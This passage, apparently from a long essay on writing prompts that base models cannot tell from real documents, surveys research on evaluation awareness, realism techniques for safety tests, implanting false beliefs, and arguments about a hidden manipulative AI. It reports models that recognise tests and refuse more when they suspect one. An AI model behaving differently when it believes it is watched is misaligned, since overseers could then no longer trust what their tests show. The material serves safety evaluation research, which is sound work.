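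The answers also depend heavily on the question. When asked what had motivated the interaction, GPT-5.4 classed almost none of the transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests, but when asked where the interaction had come from, it classed about nine in ten of them as tests. A coding task taken from a real project can look like real work and still be recognisable as part of a benchmark, so there is no single answer to whether GPT-5.4 "noticed".

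The identity of the model that wrote the replies in an ordinary transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like ordinary use, and a further analysis attributed the differences mainly to writing style, not to what the users had asked for. A recent model can therefore be sensitive to another model's style, and a disguised document drafted by an assistant may carry the assistant's style.

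Models sometimes raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of alignment tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

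Some of these remarks are false alarms. When Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 real users' harmful requests, both models still wrote about being tested in roughly 1% of cases. Their pairwise judge also rated real harmful conversations as less realistic than real coding sessions. A high rate of suspicion may partly reflect a model's tendency to treat anything strange as a test, not just its skill at detecting tests.

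### Whether larger models notice more

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that models' recognition of tests rises with size according to a power law. They applied probes to instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using test and deployment items from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They report results for 15 models from four families but name only ten models in those families, and they tested only one size of GPT-OSS. The largest Gemma 3 model they tested didn't fit the pattern.

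They also left out the Qwen models, which showed no rise with size, saying that these models may have seen benchmark questions during training. In an appendix, they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, and the default gave a substantially higher peak score than the other two. The choice of chat template can therefore change a score that the paper attributes to the model's size.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family and included Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly to classify each of the dataset's 400 items as evaluation or deployment, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

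| Model | Parameters | Best probe score (AUROC) | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
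| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

With 400 items, chance can move one of these AUROC scores by about 0.05 in either direction, so the smaller differences among the Qwen models may be noise. The decline in Gemma is too large for that. The two measures also give different results, since the Qwen models with the best probe scores did no better than guessing when asked.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the questions. The models couldn't reproduce the last 40% of a question from the first 60%, and the questions were no more familiar to them than similar ones. These results don't rule out general exposure to writing about AI evaluation, but they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

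The studies indicate that successive commercial assistants have become better at identifying tests when asked, but don't establish that this ability generally increases with model size. The assistants differ in training as well as size, and the newer ones were probably trained on more text about AI evaluation. Among open models of up to 70 billion parameters, parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how well a model recognizes tests.

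Size may have more effect on which cues a model uses. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models explain why a text did or didn't look like a test, then used a larger model to sort the explanations. For models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or obviously artificial details such as mock websites. For models near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while the share based on recognising a benchmark or reasoning about the text's purpose rose to about 35%.

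The paper acknowledges that a model's explanation may not be its real reason. A second method is more direct because it estimates how much each token contributed to the answer. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in the larger one. The larger model seems to rely on more of the text, which makes it harder to find a few words to remove.

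Singh and Chaudhary then had a language model edit 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as tests, replacing wording that suggested a test with wording that suggested ordinary use. On average, 48% of the labels changed. The rate did not fall steadily with model size. It was 46.5% for the smallest model, 56% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 40.5% for the 12-billion one. Some labels might have changed after any rewording, because prompts selected for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the second time. When the researchers also altered the models' activations, about 70% of the labels changed.

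### Making tests look like ordinary use

People who test assistants have the same problem as people who disguise prompts, and they have measured how well several remedies work. Much of this work uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, plays the users and tools in a simulated situation while another model responds. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

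Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a realism classifier that checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it seems implausible. In the instructions that set up each scenario, the developers also added background and more varied names and places, removed statements that nobody was watching, and moved temptations to later in the conversation.

For Claude models, the classifier reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the revised instructions by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a model that mentioned a test in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16% with both changes. Anthropic refined the changes using what models said about being tested, and it has no firm evidence on how much unspoken recognition fell.

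Greater realism also made the temptations less obvious. Some models overlooked them, so the scenario no longer tested what it was meant to. A prompt writer can make a similar mistake by surrounding the important part of a document with so much natural detail that the continuation doesn't address that part.

Kissane and colleagues achieved a larger change by giving the auditor real material. In their scenarios, an assistant has to fix a program that can't pass one of its tests, and is told not to alter the tests. An auditor that invented everything had a realism win rate of 4.6%, compared with 32.8% for one that could borrow from a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Material less closely related to the task worked almost as well. But real material did not help in simulated chat, so the result may be specific to coding, where a plausible project contains many files that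 are hard to invent.

The method also failed when the situation was implausible. In one scenario, the assistant learned that it was about to be shut down and had a way to prevent this. With real material alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised it to 15%, and adding real material to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. Following Souly and colleagues, both Kissane and colleagues and Anthropic separate cues in the surroundings, such as invented tool output, from cues in the task. Cues in the task are hard to remove because they are often the reason for running the test.

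Another approach, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed in a 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, is to remove the assistant's last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. Everything before that reply is authentic, but the earlier replies still come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that its style remained detectable. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's identity explained about as much of the variation in scores as when they replaced none. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one under test.

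For a base model, the equivalent is to cut off a real document where the continuation should begin. The writer doesn't have to invent anything, but needs a document whose next passage would cover what they want to know. Changing a few details in a real surveyor's report is a reasonable compromise, because most of the text remains authentic.

### What carries over to base models

The tests and controls apply to base models, but most of the scores don't. They usually measure whether a model can tell a test from a real person's conversation with a chatbot, and both are queries to a model. An assistant could separate the two perfectly and still be unable to tell a real parish newsletter from an invented one. A base model, in turn, might recognise an invented newsletter as a prompt without having any concept of being tested.

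The upper limit proposed by Li and colleagues doesn't apply to base models either. An assistant that can't identify a test when asked may well behave as if it hasn't noticed one. But a base model doesn't have to answer questions about its input, and a cue it couldn't name may still change the probabilities of its next words.

The most relevant evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model family with released versions from several stages of training. Even before any post-training, Heidari and colleagues' probe separated test items from chat messages in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and then stayed about the same. Fine-tuning also changed the probe's direction. The directions before and after it had a similarity of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, where 1 means identical,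 while those from later stages differed little from one another.

The base models almost never mentioned being evaluated. Given items from the honesty test, the smaller one did so in about 0.5% of its outputs and the larger one in 0.9%, compared with 3.7% and 3.4% after fine-tuning. A sample of 100 outputs from the smaller base model would have had about a 60% chance of containing no mentions, even though the model's activations distinguished these items from ordinary messages. Finding no mentions in a set of continuations is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. The activations don't show that the base model had inferred it was being tested, since they may only have been tracking topic or style.

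In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues listed as an open problem whether language models can tell real internet text from prompts written for them. An experiment could test this with obscure real documents that the model hadn't seen in training and human-written imitations matched for subject, period and length. Each text would stop at the same kind of place, and the test would compare the probabilities the model gives to a human and a machine source. Repeating this across several sizes of one base-model family would show whether larger models are better at detecting the imitations. Running it before and after post-training would show how far the figures for assistants apply to base models.

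## Whether a carefully built prompt gives itself away by being improbable

Without such an experiment, the main reason to expect a strong model to detect a good imitation is an argument about probability, which Hubinger and colleagues make briefly. If an observation is unlikely enough, a predictor may assign a higher probability to someone having invented the text to extract a prediction than to real events having led to it. For example, if a report says that one pill cured every cancer patient in a trial last Tuesday, a fairly good explanation is that someone wrote it to prompt a language model, whereas a report that a village bridge will close for repairs needs no such explanation. Correct formatting and consistent dates don't help much with the cancer report, because its content is the cue.

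### The odds that a text is a query

Bayes' rule gives the argument a precise form:

odds(query | x) = odds(query) × P(x | query) / P(x | document)

Here x is the whole prompt, "query" means someone wrote it for a language model, and "document" means it is a found document. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how common queries are relative to documents before the predictor reads anything. The second is the likelihood ratio, now for the whole text instead of a single cue.

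A low probability alone does not show that a page was written as a prompt. If a model gives each token of a 400-token parish newsletter an average probability of one in eight, the whole page has a probability of about one in 10³⁶¹, whether the newsletter is real or invented. The exact wording would be about as hard to predict from someone writing a prompt as from someone writing a real newsletter, so the two tiny probabilities mostly cancel, and only their ratio affects the odds that the page is a prompt.

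Small differences in token probability can still add up over a page. The table assumes prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a prompt of 400 tokens. It expresses evidence as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in nats, so a token that carries 0.01 nats is about 1% more probable in a query than in a document.

| Average evidence for a query, per token | Likelihood ratio for 400 tokens | Odds of query to document | Tokens needed for even odds |
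|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 nats | 1/55 | 1 to 546,000 | Never reached |
| 0.01 nats | 55 | About 1 to 180 | 921 |
| 0.02 nats | 2,981 | About 1 to 3 | 461 |
| 0.05 nats | 485 million | About 49,000 to 1 | 184 |

A writer can't tell by eye whether the words of a draft are on average 1% or 5% more probable in a query, yet the resulting odds differ by a factor of almost nine million. The argument therefore can't settle the matter unless someone measures this average using the model that receives the prompt.

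Treating tokens as independent evidence is also a simplification. If the first paragraph is stilted, a stilted second paragraph is likely whether the text came from a clumsy human author or a prompt writer, so the second paragraph adds less evidence than the first. If only the first 100 tokens added new evidence, at 0.05 nats each, the odds would stop at about 1 to 67.

On average, though, prompts would give a perfect predictor evidence that they are prompts. Let Q be the distribution of prompts and D the distribution of documents. For a text drawn from Q, the expected evidence is Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/D(x)), summed over all possible texts. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and D are identical. But Q covers all prompts, and most of those are short instructions. A careful imitation of a surveyor's report may resemble real reports much more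 than it resembles other prompts, in which case the average evidence from such imitations is negative, as in the first row.

### When an added detail helps

Each detail a writer adds multiplies the odds that the text is a query by a ratio, which is how often the detail would appear in a query divided by how often it would appear in a document, given the rest of the text. The next table applies this to the report on 4 Mill Row, using invented rates.

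| Added detail | Rate in real reports | Rate in prompts | Effect on the odds of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is number 4 and not some other number | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | None |
| The surveyor couldn't see into the loft because the hatch was painted shut | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | Divides them by 10 |
| The surveyor has won three national awards | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250 | Multiplies them by 20 |
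| The next section gives the true cause of the damp in full | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | Multiplies them by 100 |

The painted hatch is rarer in real reports than the house number, but it makes the prompt more believable because surveyors run into this nuisance and prompt writers seldom think of it. The last detail, the promise that the report will answer Mrs Anstey's question, does the most to make the prompt less believable, because it helps whoever wrote the prompt and she doesn't need it.

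The rates in the table cover only the content of a detail, but its wording is also evidence. If the writer's style adds 0.05 nats of evidence per token that the text is a query, a 20-token sentence adds one nat, which multiplies the odds of a query by 2.7. The painted hatch is still worth including, but padding a prompt with neutral details makes the disguise slightly worse.

### What is easier to check than to fake

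Hubinger and colleagues doubt that disguising prompts can work in the end, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that was published as a factoring challenge and is the product of two primes. A single multiplication would confirm the primes, but nobody has found them. The largest number of this kind factored so far has 829 binary digits and took about 2,700 core-years of computing. Factoring RSA-2048 with the same method would take on the order of a hundred billion times as much work.

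Suppose a prompt is written as a mathematics journal from 2050 that prints the factors of a number the writer can't factor. A model that can multiply will detect wrong factors, so the writer has to leave them out and let the model fill the gap with the most plausible continuation. Hubinger and colleagues say a writer might be able to avoid every such giveaway, but that it would be tricky to be confident of having done so.

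The odds formula shows when such an omission becomes a cue, as it may in the email that lacks only its cryptographic signature. If 5% of genuine recent emails shown with their technical headers have no signature and every fake has none, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the same message is quoted in a forum thread, the ratio is close to 1, because quoted emails normally have no technical headers, whether or not they are genuine. The ratio is also close to 1 for an email dated 1995, because mail servers only began adding these signatures in the following decade.

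A writer who has to leave something out should choose a kind of document that would leave it out anyway. For example, a local newspaper in 2050 might well report that a woman from Eastmere had helped to find the factors of RSA-2048, but it probably wouldn't print them, because each is about 309 digits long.

The RSA example is a convincing proof that no disguise can be perfect for every possible content, but it shows much less about present models and ordinary prompts. A base model almost certainly can't multiply two 309-digit numbers in the single pass through its network that precedes each token. It might work out the last digit of the product, but the writer can easily get that digit right. An ordinary prompt, such as a report on a damp wall, contains nothing of this kind to check.

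The problem is familiar from style, where a reader may recognise that a passage sounds wrong without being able to write one that sounds right. The reasoning models, for example, could often reject their own imitations of nineteenth-century prose. Hubinger and colleagues add that for some classes of problem, generating may instead be easier than checking. Inventing an unremarkable villager seems to be one of these, since it takes a few seconds and a model that has never seen the parish records cannot find out whether he existed.

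### A hidden AI as the explanation

In a more alarming version of the argument, the alternative explanation for an improbable prompt is a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues claim that if a prompt describes something less probable than a malign superintelligence already existing, the predictor should expect the text to come from that superintelligence. A safe prompt would therefore have to describe something at least as probable as such an AI already existing.

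The derivation is clearest in an earlier forum post by james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. (The second name is Hubinger's on the forum.) Their imagined user wants to read the results of a worldwide effort to make AI safe. The user writes press statements, news articles and research papers in which everyone has suddenly agreed on the effort, then ends the prompt with the title of a paper that surveys ten years of it. Let x be the probability that the described events happen naturally, and a the probability that they happen if a manipulative AI is secretly in control. Then

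odds(hidden AI | events) = odds(hidden AI) × a / x

James.lucassen and evhub set a to about 1. The next table does the same and starts from a 1% probability of a hidden AI.

| Probability that the events happen naturally | Probability that no hidden AI is behind them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

These figures rest on several assumptions. The predictor must be extremely capable, have a detailed model of the world, and give the hidden AI some probability to begin with. That AI must know that people elsewhere consult predictors, and it must want to influence them, perhaps because it suspects that it exists only inside such a prediction. It must also foresee what the prompt will describe and be able to arrange it. james.lucassen and evhub also count any output from such an AI as a complete loss, however well or badly the model imitates it.

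The assumption about foresight matters most. Without it, the claim would imply that a superintelligence probably wrote any 400-token prompt, even a parish newsletter, because every prompt of that length is far less probable than a hidden AI by any sensible estimate. But a hidden AI that wanted to plant a newsletter would be very unlikely to choose that exact wording, so *a* is also tiny, which cancels the effect of the prompt's low probability. Hubinger and colleagues accept in a footnote that the floor falls in proportion if the AI is less than certain to match the prompt. The danger is then limited to broad events that a manipulator could expect people to ask about, such as a sudden solution to the alignment problem.

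Adam Jermyn, who also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggested in a comment on the post that the user could make *a* small by preparing ten different conditions that would all serve the purpose and choosing one at random. The AI could then only guess which one the user chose, with at most a one in ten chance of being right. For instance, a thousand weather patterns might each push the imagined world's politics in a useful direction, and nobody could foresee which one the user would pick.

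In reply, james.lucassen worked through a small example. If a helpful event has a natural probability of 1/4 and the AI is sure to arrange it, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 4. If the condition is instead chosen at random from four such events, the AI guesses which one was chosen a quarter of the time, so the odds don't change. But if the four events are mutually exclusive, they cover every possibility, and one of them would have happened without any condition. If each has a probability of 1/8, the random choice multiplies the odds by 2, and so does conditioning on "one of these four happens", which has a probability of 1/2. Jermyn accepted that the advice reduces to using the least specific condition that achieves the goal, and james.lucassen said he would want a proper proof before giving up on randomising altogether.

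This is consistent with the house number example, where a specific detail didn't give the prompt away. Someone writing a prompt has to pick a house number from the same range as a real street, so the number doesn't help to tell a prompt from a real document. It would count against the natural explanation if the rival explanation predicted that exact number, for example because an AI had arranged in advance for it to be 4. Specific details are therefore safe for a writer who mainly worries that the model will recognize the prompt as a query, as long as real documents have them too.

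A writer can also try to lower the starting probability of a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts in which a war, a solar flare or a collapse in chip production has stopped AI development. Such an event makes a future superintelligence less likely, but it can't lower the chance that one already exists, and the event is itself improbable. The probabilities that matter are also the predictor's, so if it gives nuclear war a much lower probability than the writer does, a prompt describing one may be less likely than a hidden AI without the writer knowing. Setting the prompt at an earlier date is simpler, because hardly anything in 1995 suggests a hidden superintelligence.

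Feeding the output of one prompt into the next raises the risk. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than after a year, so each round makes the whole text less probable. Separate prompts avoid this buildup. Suppose the prior probability of a hidden AI is 1%. A prompt that combines two independent claims, each 10% likely, has about an even chance of being free of the hidden AI. If each claim gets its own prompt, each prompt has a 91% chance, and the chance that both are free of it is about 82%. The risk still grows with the number of prompts, unless the prediction about whether such an AI exists is the same every time.

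Hubinger and colleagues describe a second lower limit, the probability the predictor gives to its training data having come from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could arrange an improbable event, such as a very lucky result from a random number generator. Giving the prompt an earlier date doesn't help, because the whole past could be simulated. This problem arises only if the model searches very broadly for explanations of its data, but Hubinger and colleagues see no easy way to rule it out by choosing prompts.

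Neither floor seems close for present base models. The calculation by james.lucassen and evhub compares two worlds in which the press statements are genuine, and leaves out the possibility that somebody invented them for a prompt. That explanation should be much more probable than a hidden superintelligence, which is speculative, because the training data contains collections of invented prompts. The hidden AI becomes more of a concern if developers train a model to predict the document even when the prompt looks like a query, since the probability of a query then has to shift to the remaining explanations. Even then, the model may settle on the milder explanation that research in general is further along. Hubinger and colleagues note that this would limit how improbable the prompt can seem, and therefore how weird the predictions can get.

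### Ordinary documents and private prompts

Most useful documents contain nothing improbable. The owner of a damp cottage doesn't need a breakthrough in building science. A surveyor's report from 2009 is a common kind of text that many surveyors could have written, so no hidden AI is needed to explain it. Neither floor therefore applies in everyday use. However, evidence from wording still builds up slowly, in a dull prompt as much as in a sensational one.

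Another reply is that the prior odds of a private prompt should be negligible for a predictor that models only its training corpus, because such a prompt will never enter the corpus. The predictor would treat the text as a document that somebody collected. But the corpus may include collections of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding something to the prompt that rules out such a collection or removing prompts from the training data, though someone using a finished model can do only the first.

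Reducing the prior has a limited effect. If queries make up one document in a million instead of one in 10,000, the odds of a query fall by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, another 92 tokens offset this. The 400-token prompt in the table still ends at about 485 to 1 in favour of a query.

The kind of prompt that reaches the corpus probably matters more. Prompt collections are full of instructions, role assignments and templates with blanks, but few contain a complete surveyor's report with no sign of a request. A predictor that learned what queries look like from such collections should therefore assign the report a lower P(x | query). This advantage would shrink if many people published prompts disguised as documents, along with the models' continuations.

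It is also unclear how strongly pre-training teaches a model to detect prompts. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar question, whether a predictor will take account of its own influence on the world. Its predictions never influenced its training data, so training gave it no incentive either to consider that influence or to ignore it, and what it does depends on how it generalises. Likewise, a model never saw a private prompt in training, so training never rewarded it for recognising one or for treating one as a document.

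Training puts some pressure on a model to recognise the prompts in its corpus, because a different kind of text follows them. If they make up one document in 10,000, and recognising them lowers the loss on those documents by 0.5 nats per token, the average loss over the whole corpus falls by 0.00005 nats per token. That is very little, but models learn about many subjects that are just as rare, so training should make a model good at spotting the kind of prompt that gets published. The missing experiment would test whether this skill extends to carefully disguised prompts. James.lucassen and evhub also list as an unsolved problem whether a superhuman model would find fake documents obvious even after a great deal of work on them.

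### Which false facts models accept

Experiments with false facts give some evidence of how models respond to implausible content. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, believe 24 false claims of four kinds. Egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, are technical errors. The other two kinds are invented events dated before the end of the model's training data and invented events dated after it.

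The researchers compared three methods, two of which are relevant here. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, then used the best one. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

With either method, the model used most of the claims, though not the egregious ones, in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claim. When the researchers told the model to distrust what it had been taught and reason from first principles, belief from prompts dropped substantially, while belief from training mostly held. The same happened when a second model argued against the claim over several turns. A model can therefore go along with a text in its prompt without treating it as true.

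Plausibility predicted well which claims the training could implant. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model's own 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor. A prompt writer with access to the model's probabilities can use the first method to check a claim before building a document around it.

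Some other findings concern whether training on thousands of documents can change what a model believes. Making the documents more realistic increased belief much less than making them consistent and direct, even though the originals contained obvious blanks such as "[Name Here]". Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference. These findings don't show that a blank in a single prompt is harmless, because a model could accept the claim and still recognise the text as artificial.

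Another test applied probes to the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted by training. The probes picked out most of the false facts. They failed on every invented event dated after the training data and on three of the five dated before it, so this method could not distinguish those events from real knowledge. The researchers found that one probe relied on features for hypothetical situations and for "normalness". The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe exploited this, and caution that it need not mean the model disbelieved the facts.

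Prompt writers can easily make the same mistake. One of the synthetic texts, about baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, said the temperature was "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol". If everyone baked at 450°F, a recipe would just give the number. An author who argues for a document's premise, or marvels at it, seems to find it odd.

The simplest prompt is a single sentence that states a false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put such sentences in a marked field in the instructions to Qwen3-8B. In one test with 80 facts, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. The researchers also translated activations from the middle of the network into vocabulary, and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more while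 the model read text that repeated a false fact than they did without the fact.

Standard truth probes had given a different result for the prompts in the 2025 study, where all but the egregious claims mostly registered as true. This may be because the prompts were longer and had been selected for being convincing, but the study also used a much larger model and a different measurement.

Plausibility didn't always help with the bare sentences either. After Sutradhar and Roger had trained the model on documents about many such facts, it still tended to cite the prompt for events dated after its original training data, even though nothing contradicted them. They attribute this to the model having no earlier knowledge of these events, which left the prompt as its only source. They also found that models acted on false facts more often when the facts came in a narrative style, which mildly supports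 putting a claim into a proper document instead of announcing it.

Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents worked better as models grew, even for models that knew about the technique. By contrast, Sutradhar and Roger, who tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, expect that more capable models could be harder to convince because they have firmer knowledge and are better at noticing conflicts with it. This is a conjecture, and neither study measured how a model's size affects its belief in a prompt without additional training.

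A model can also disbelieve a claim without recognising that it is being queried. The web is full of errors, hoaxes and crank theories, so if a page says gravity follows an inverse cube law, a base model may be much more likely to infer a confused author or a novel than a prompt. Whichever it infers, the prompt writer no longer gets the continuation a reliable author would write. All of these experiments also used assistants rather than base models.

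One measurement from the second study would work on a base model without changes. It compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after the words "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". The researchers used 24 real names and two kinds of fictional ones, famous names and newly invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model separated the real names from both kinds, even though it could never have seen the invented ones. Presumably it treats an unfamiliar name for a mineral or river as a sign that the thing is fictional. An invented mineral or river in a prompt is therefore a cue that an invented surveyor probably isn't, since most real surveyors are just as unfamiliar to the model.

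## What to do if the predictor recognises the prompt anyway

A base model that treats an unfamiliar mineral as fictional may also detect invented details that the writer never thought to check. Detection matters only if it changes the continuation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding a prompt can ultimately work, so they put more hope in a predictor that recognises the prompt and continues the document anyway.

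### Two predictors that fit the same training data

Suppose a base model receives the surveyor's report on 4 Mill Row and infers that the cottage's owner wrote it as a prompt. A corpus predictor estimates what would follow if the same text had appeared in its training corpus, so it writes the surveyor's discussion. A stream predictor estimates what comes next in the text it is reading, so it may continue the owner's prompt with another finding or a line saying that the discussion should be short.

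Let C mean that the text came from the training corpus, and let w be the probability the model gives to the text having come from somewhere else. For a prompt x and a continuation c, the corpus predictor outputs P(c | x, C). The stream predictor outputs

(1 − w) · P(c | x, C) + w · P(c | x, not C).

All the training documents came from the corpus, so the stream predictor is slightly less accurate on them whenever w is above zero. If w is 1% at the start of a document, the stream predictor's total log loss on that document is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, higher than the corpus predictor's. On a private prompt, w can be close to one, and training contained no private prompts that would have penalised this. Two models with almost the same training score can therefore continue the same prompt in completely different ways.

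The kind of predictor that training produces depends on training's inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about these biases, but they consider the corpus predictor plausible. They think a model should fairly easily be able to represent that someone is prompting it and still output what would have followed in the corpus.

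Even with a corpus predictor, the writer can't ignore cues that the text is a prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a 90% probability that the report is a private prompt, 8% that it is a real report from the web and 2% that it comes from a published collection of prompts. A corpus predictor drops the private prompt and rescales the rest, which leaves 80% for the real report and 20% for the collection. The writer gets a surveyor's discussion most of the time, and could improve the odds by removing whatever suggests a prompt collection.

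### Treating the camera as one physical process

Hubinger and colleagues want the model to treat its camera as a specific physical process for collecting data, such as copying whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. The details could be uncertain, but the model would consider only physical processes that exist today. A private prompt never passes through such a process, so the model could only predict what would follow if it had.

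Hubinger and colleagues describe a general inductor as the alternative to the fixed camera. It treats the source of its data as unknown, considers every process that could have produced the text so far and weights its predictions accordingly. Those processes include a person typing into a text box and a simulation run by a future AI. The fixed camera would rule out both, which is why they also want it for safety.

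Unfortunately, they suspect that the general inductor is simpler. It can work out the source as it reads, whereas a model with a fixed camera has to store a rule about which sources count. A model might never represent the stranger possibilities, since doing so doesn't improve its training score. But if training produces a very general method of searching for explanations, the search will include those possibilities.

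One way to make the fixed camera easier to learn is to collect the training data as simply as possible. Another is to train a small separate model to convert information about the world into the text the camera would show, so that the main model has less to learn about data collection. The small model would still have to learn the right process. Hubinger and colleagues suggest penalising it for slow computation, which might make a general inductor hard to learn.

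Later training can give the model a less definite idea of how its data is collected. More text collected in the same way as the original corpus should do little harm. Training on outputs that developers selected for high ratings may do more, because no natural process of data collection corresponds to that data.

Developers could also remove all machine-written text from the training data while keeping what people write about AI. The model might then learn that AI systems exist but that it should never predict their output. However, it would probably not learn this rule, because a few machine-written pages that slip through the filter would contradict it. A manipulative AI could also get people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

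To test whether a model has a fixed camera, Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling it that the internet has been destroyed, or that something has corrupted its data collection, and seeing how its output changes. A model with a fixed camera should presumably treat this as a line from a story or a forum post. However, a general inductor could write the same story, so an ordinary continuation is weak evidence of a fixed camera. Hubinger and colleagues expect that only interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, can show how the model gets from its picture of the world to its predictions.

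### Whether recognition changes the output

Most experiments on this question use assistants and measure how often they refuse harmful requests. Some compare outputs where the model mentions a test with outputs where it doesn't. Others change the model's reasoning or activations and see whether its behaviour changes too.

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that covered about 19 benchmarks. Models mentioned that they might be in a test in roughly 3% to 6% of outputs, and in those outputs they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

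In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined what purpose Qwen3-32B inferred for the test. They took the 55 safety-benchmark prompts that most often led the model to mention a test and generated 500 outputs for each.

| What the model's reasoning said | Refusals, all outputs pooled | Refusals, average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% | 38.8% |
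| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| The user is testing its limits | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 77.2% | 69.8% |

The 45-point gap between the first and third rows doesn't show that suspicion causes refusal. A blatant request for bomb-making instructions looks more like a test than a subtle one, and a model is also more likely to refuse it because of its content. Averaging over prompts stops a few of them from dominating the result, but each row still covers a slightly different set.

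Bharadwaj and Kirk dealt with this by comparing outputs that mentioned a test with outputs for the same question that did not. The difference in refusals varied a lot during training. It seemed to grow during the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but the results were noisy.

To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and had the model continue 50 times. They did this for 52 prompts with 11 different remarks. In the main comparison, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction, because remarks about ability are reported to make the model comply less in the results section and refuse less in the discussion. The comparison is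 also between two kinds of suspicion, so it can't show how the model would behave with none.

They also tried the reverse, cutting the reasoning off just before the sentence that mentioned a test and having the model continue from there. The model expressed the same kind of suspicion in 66% of the new continuations. The earlier text was apparently enough to produce it, so deleting the remark doesn't give a clean comparison.

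Changing the activations avoids that problem but introduces another. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive in sentences about being tested. They held 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from other sentences. Across this model and three versions of OLMo 3, the share of outputs that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

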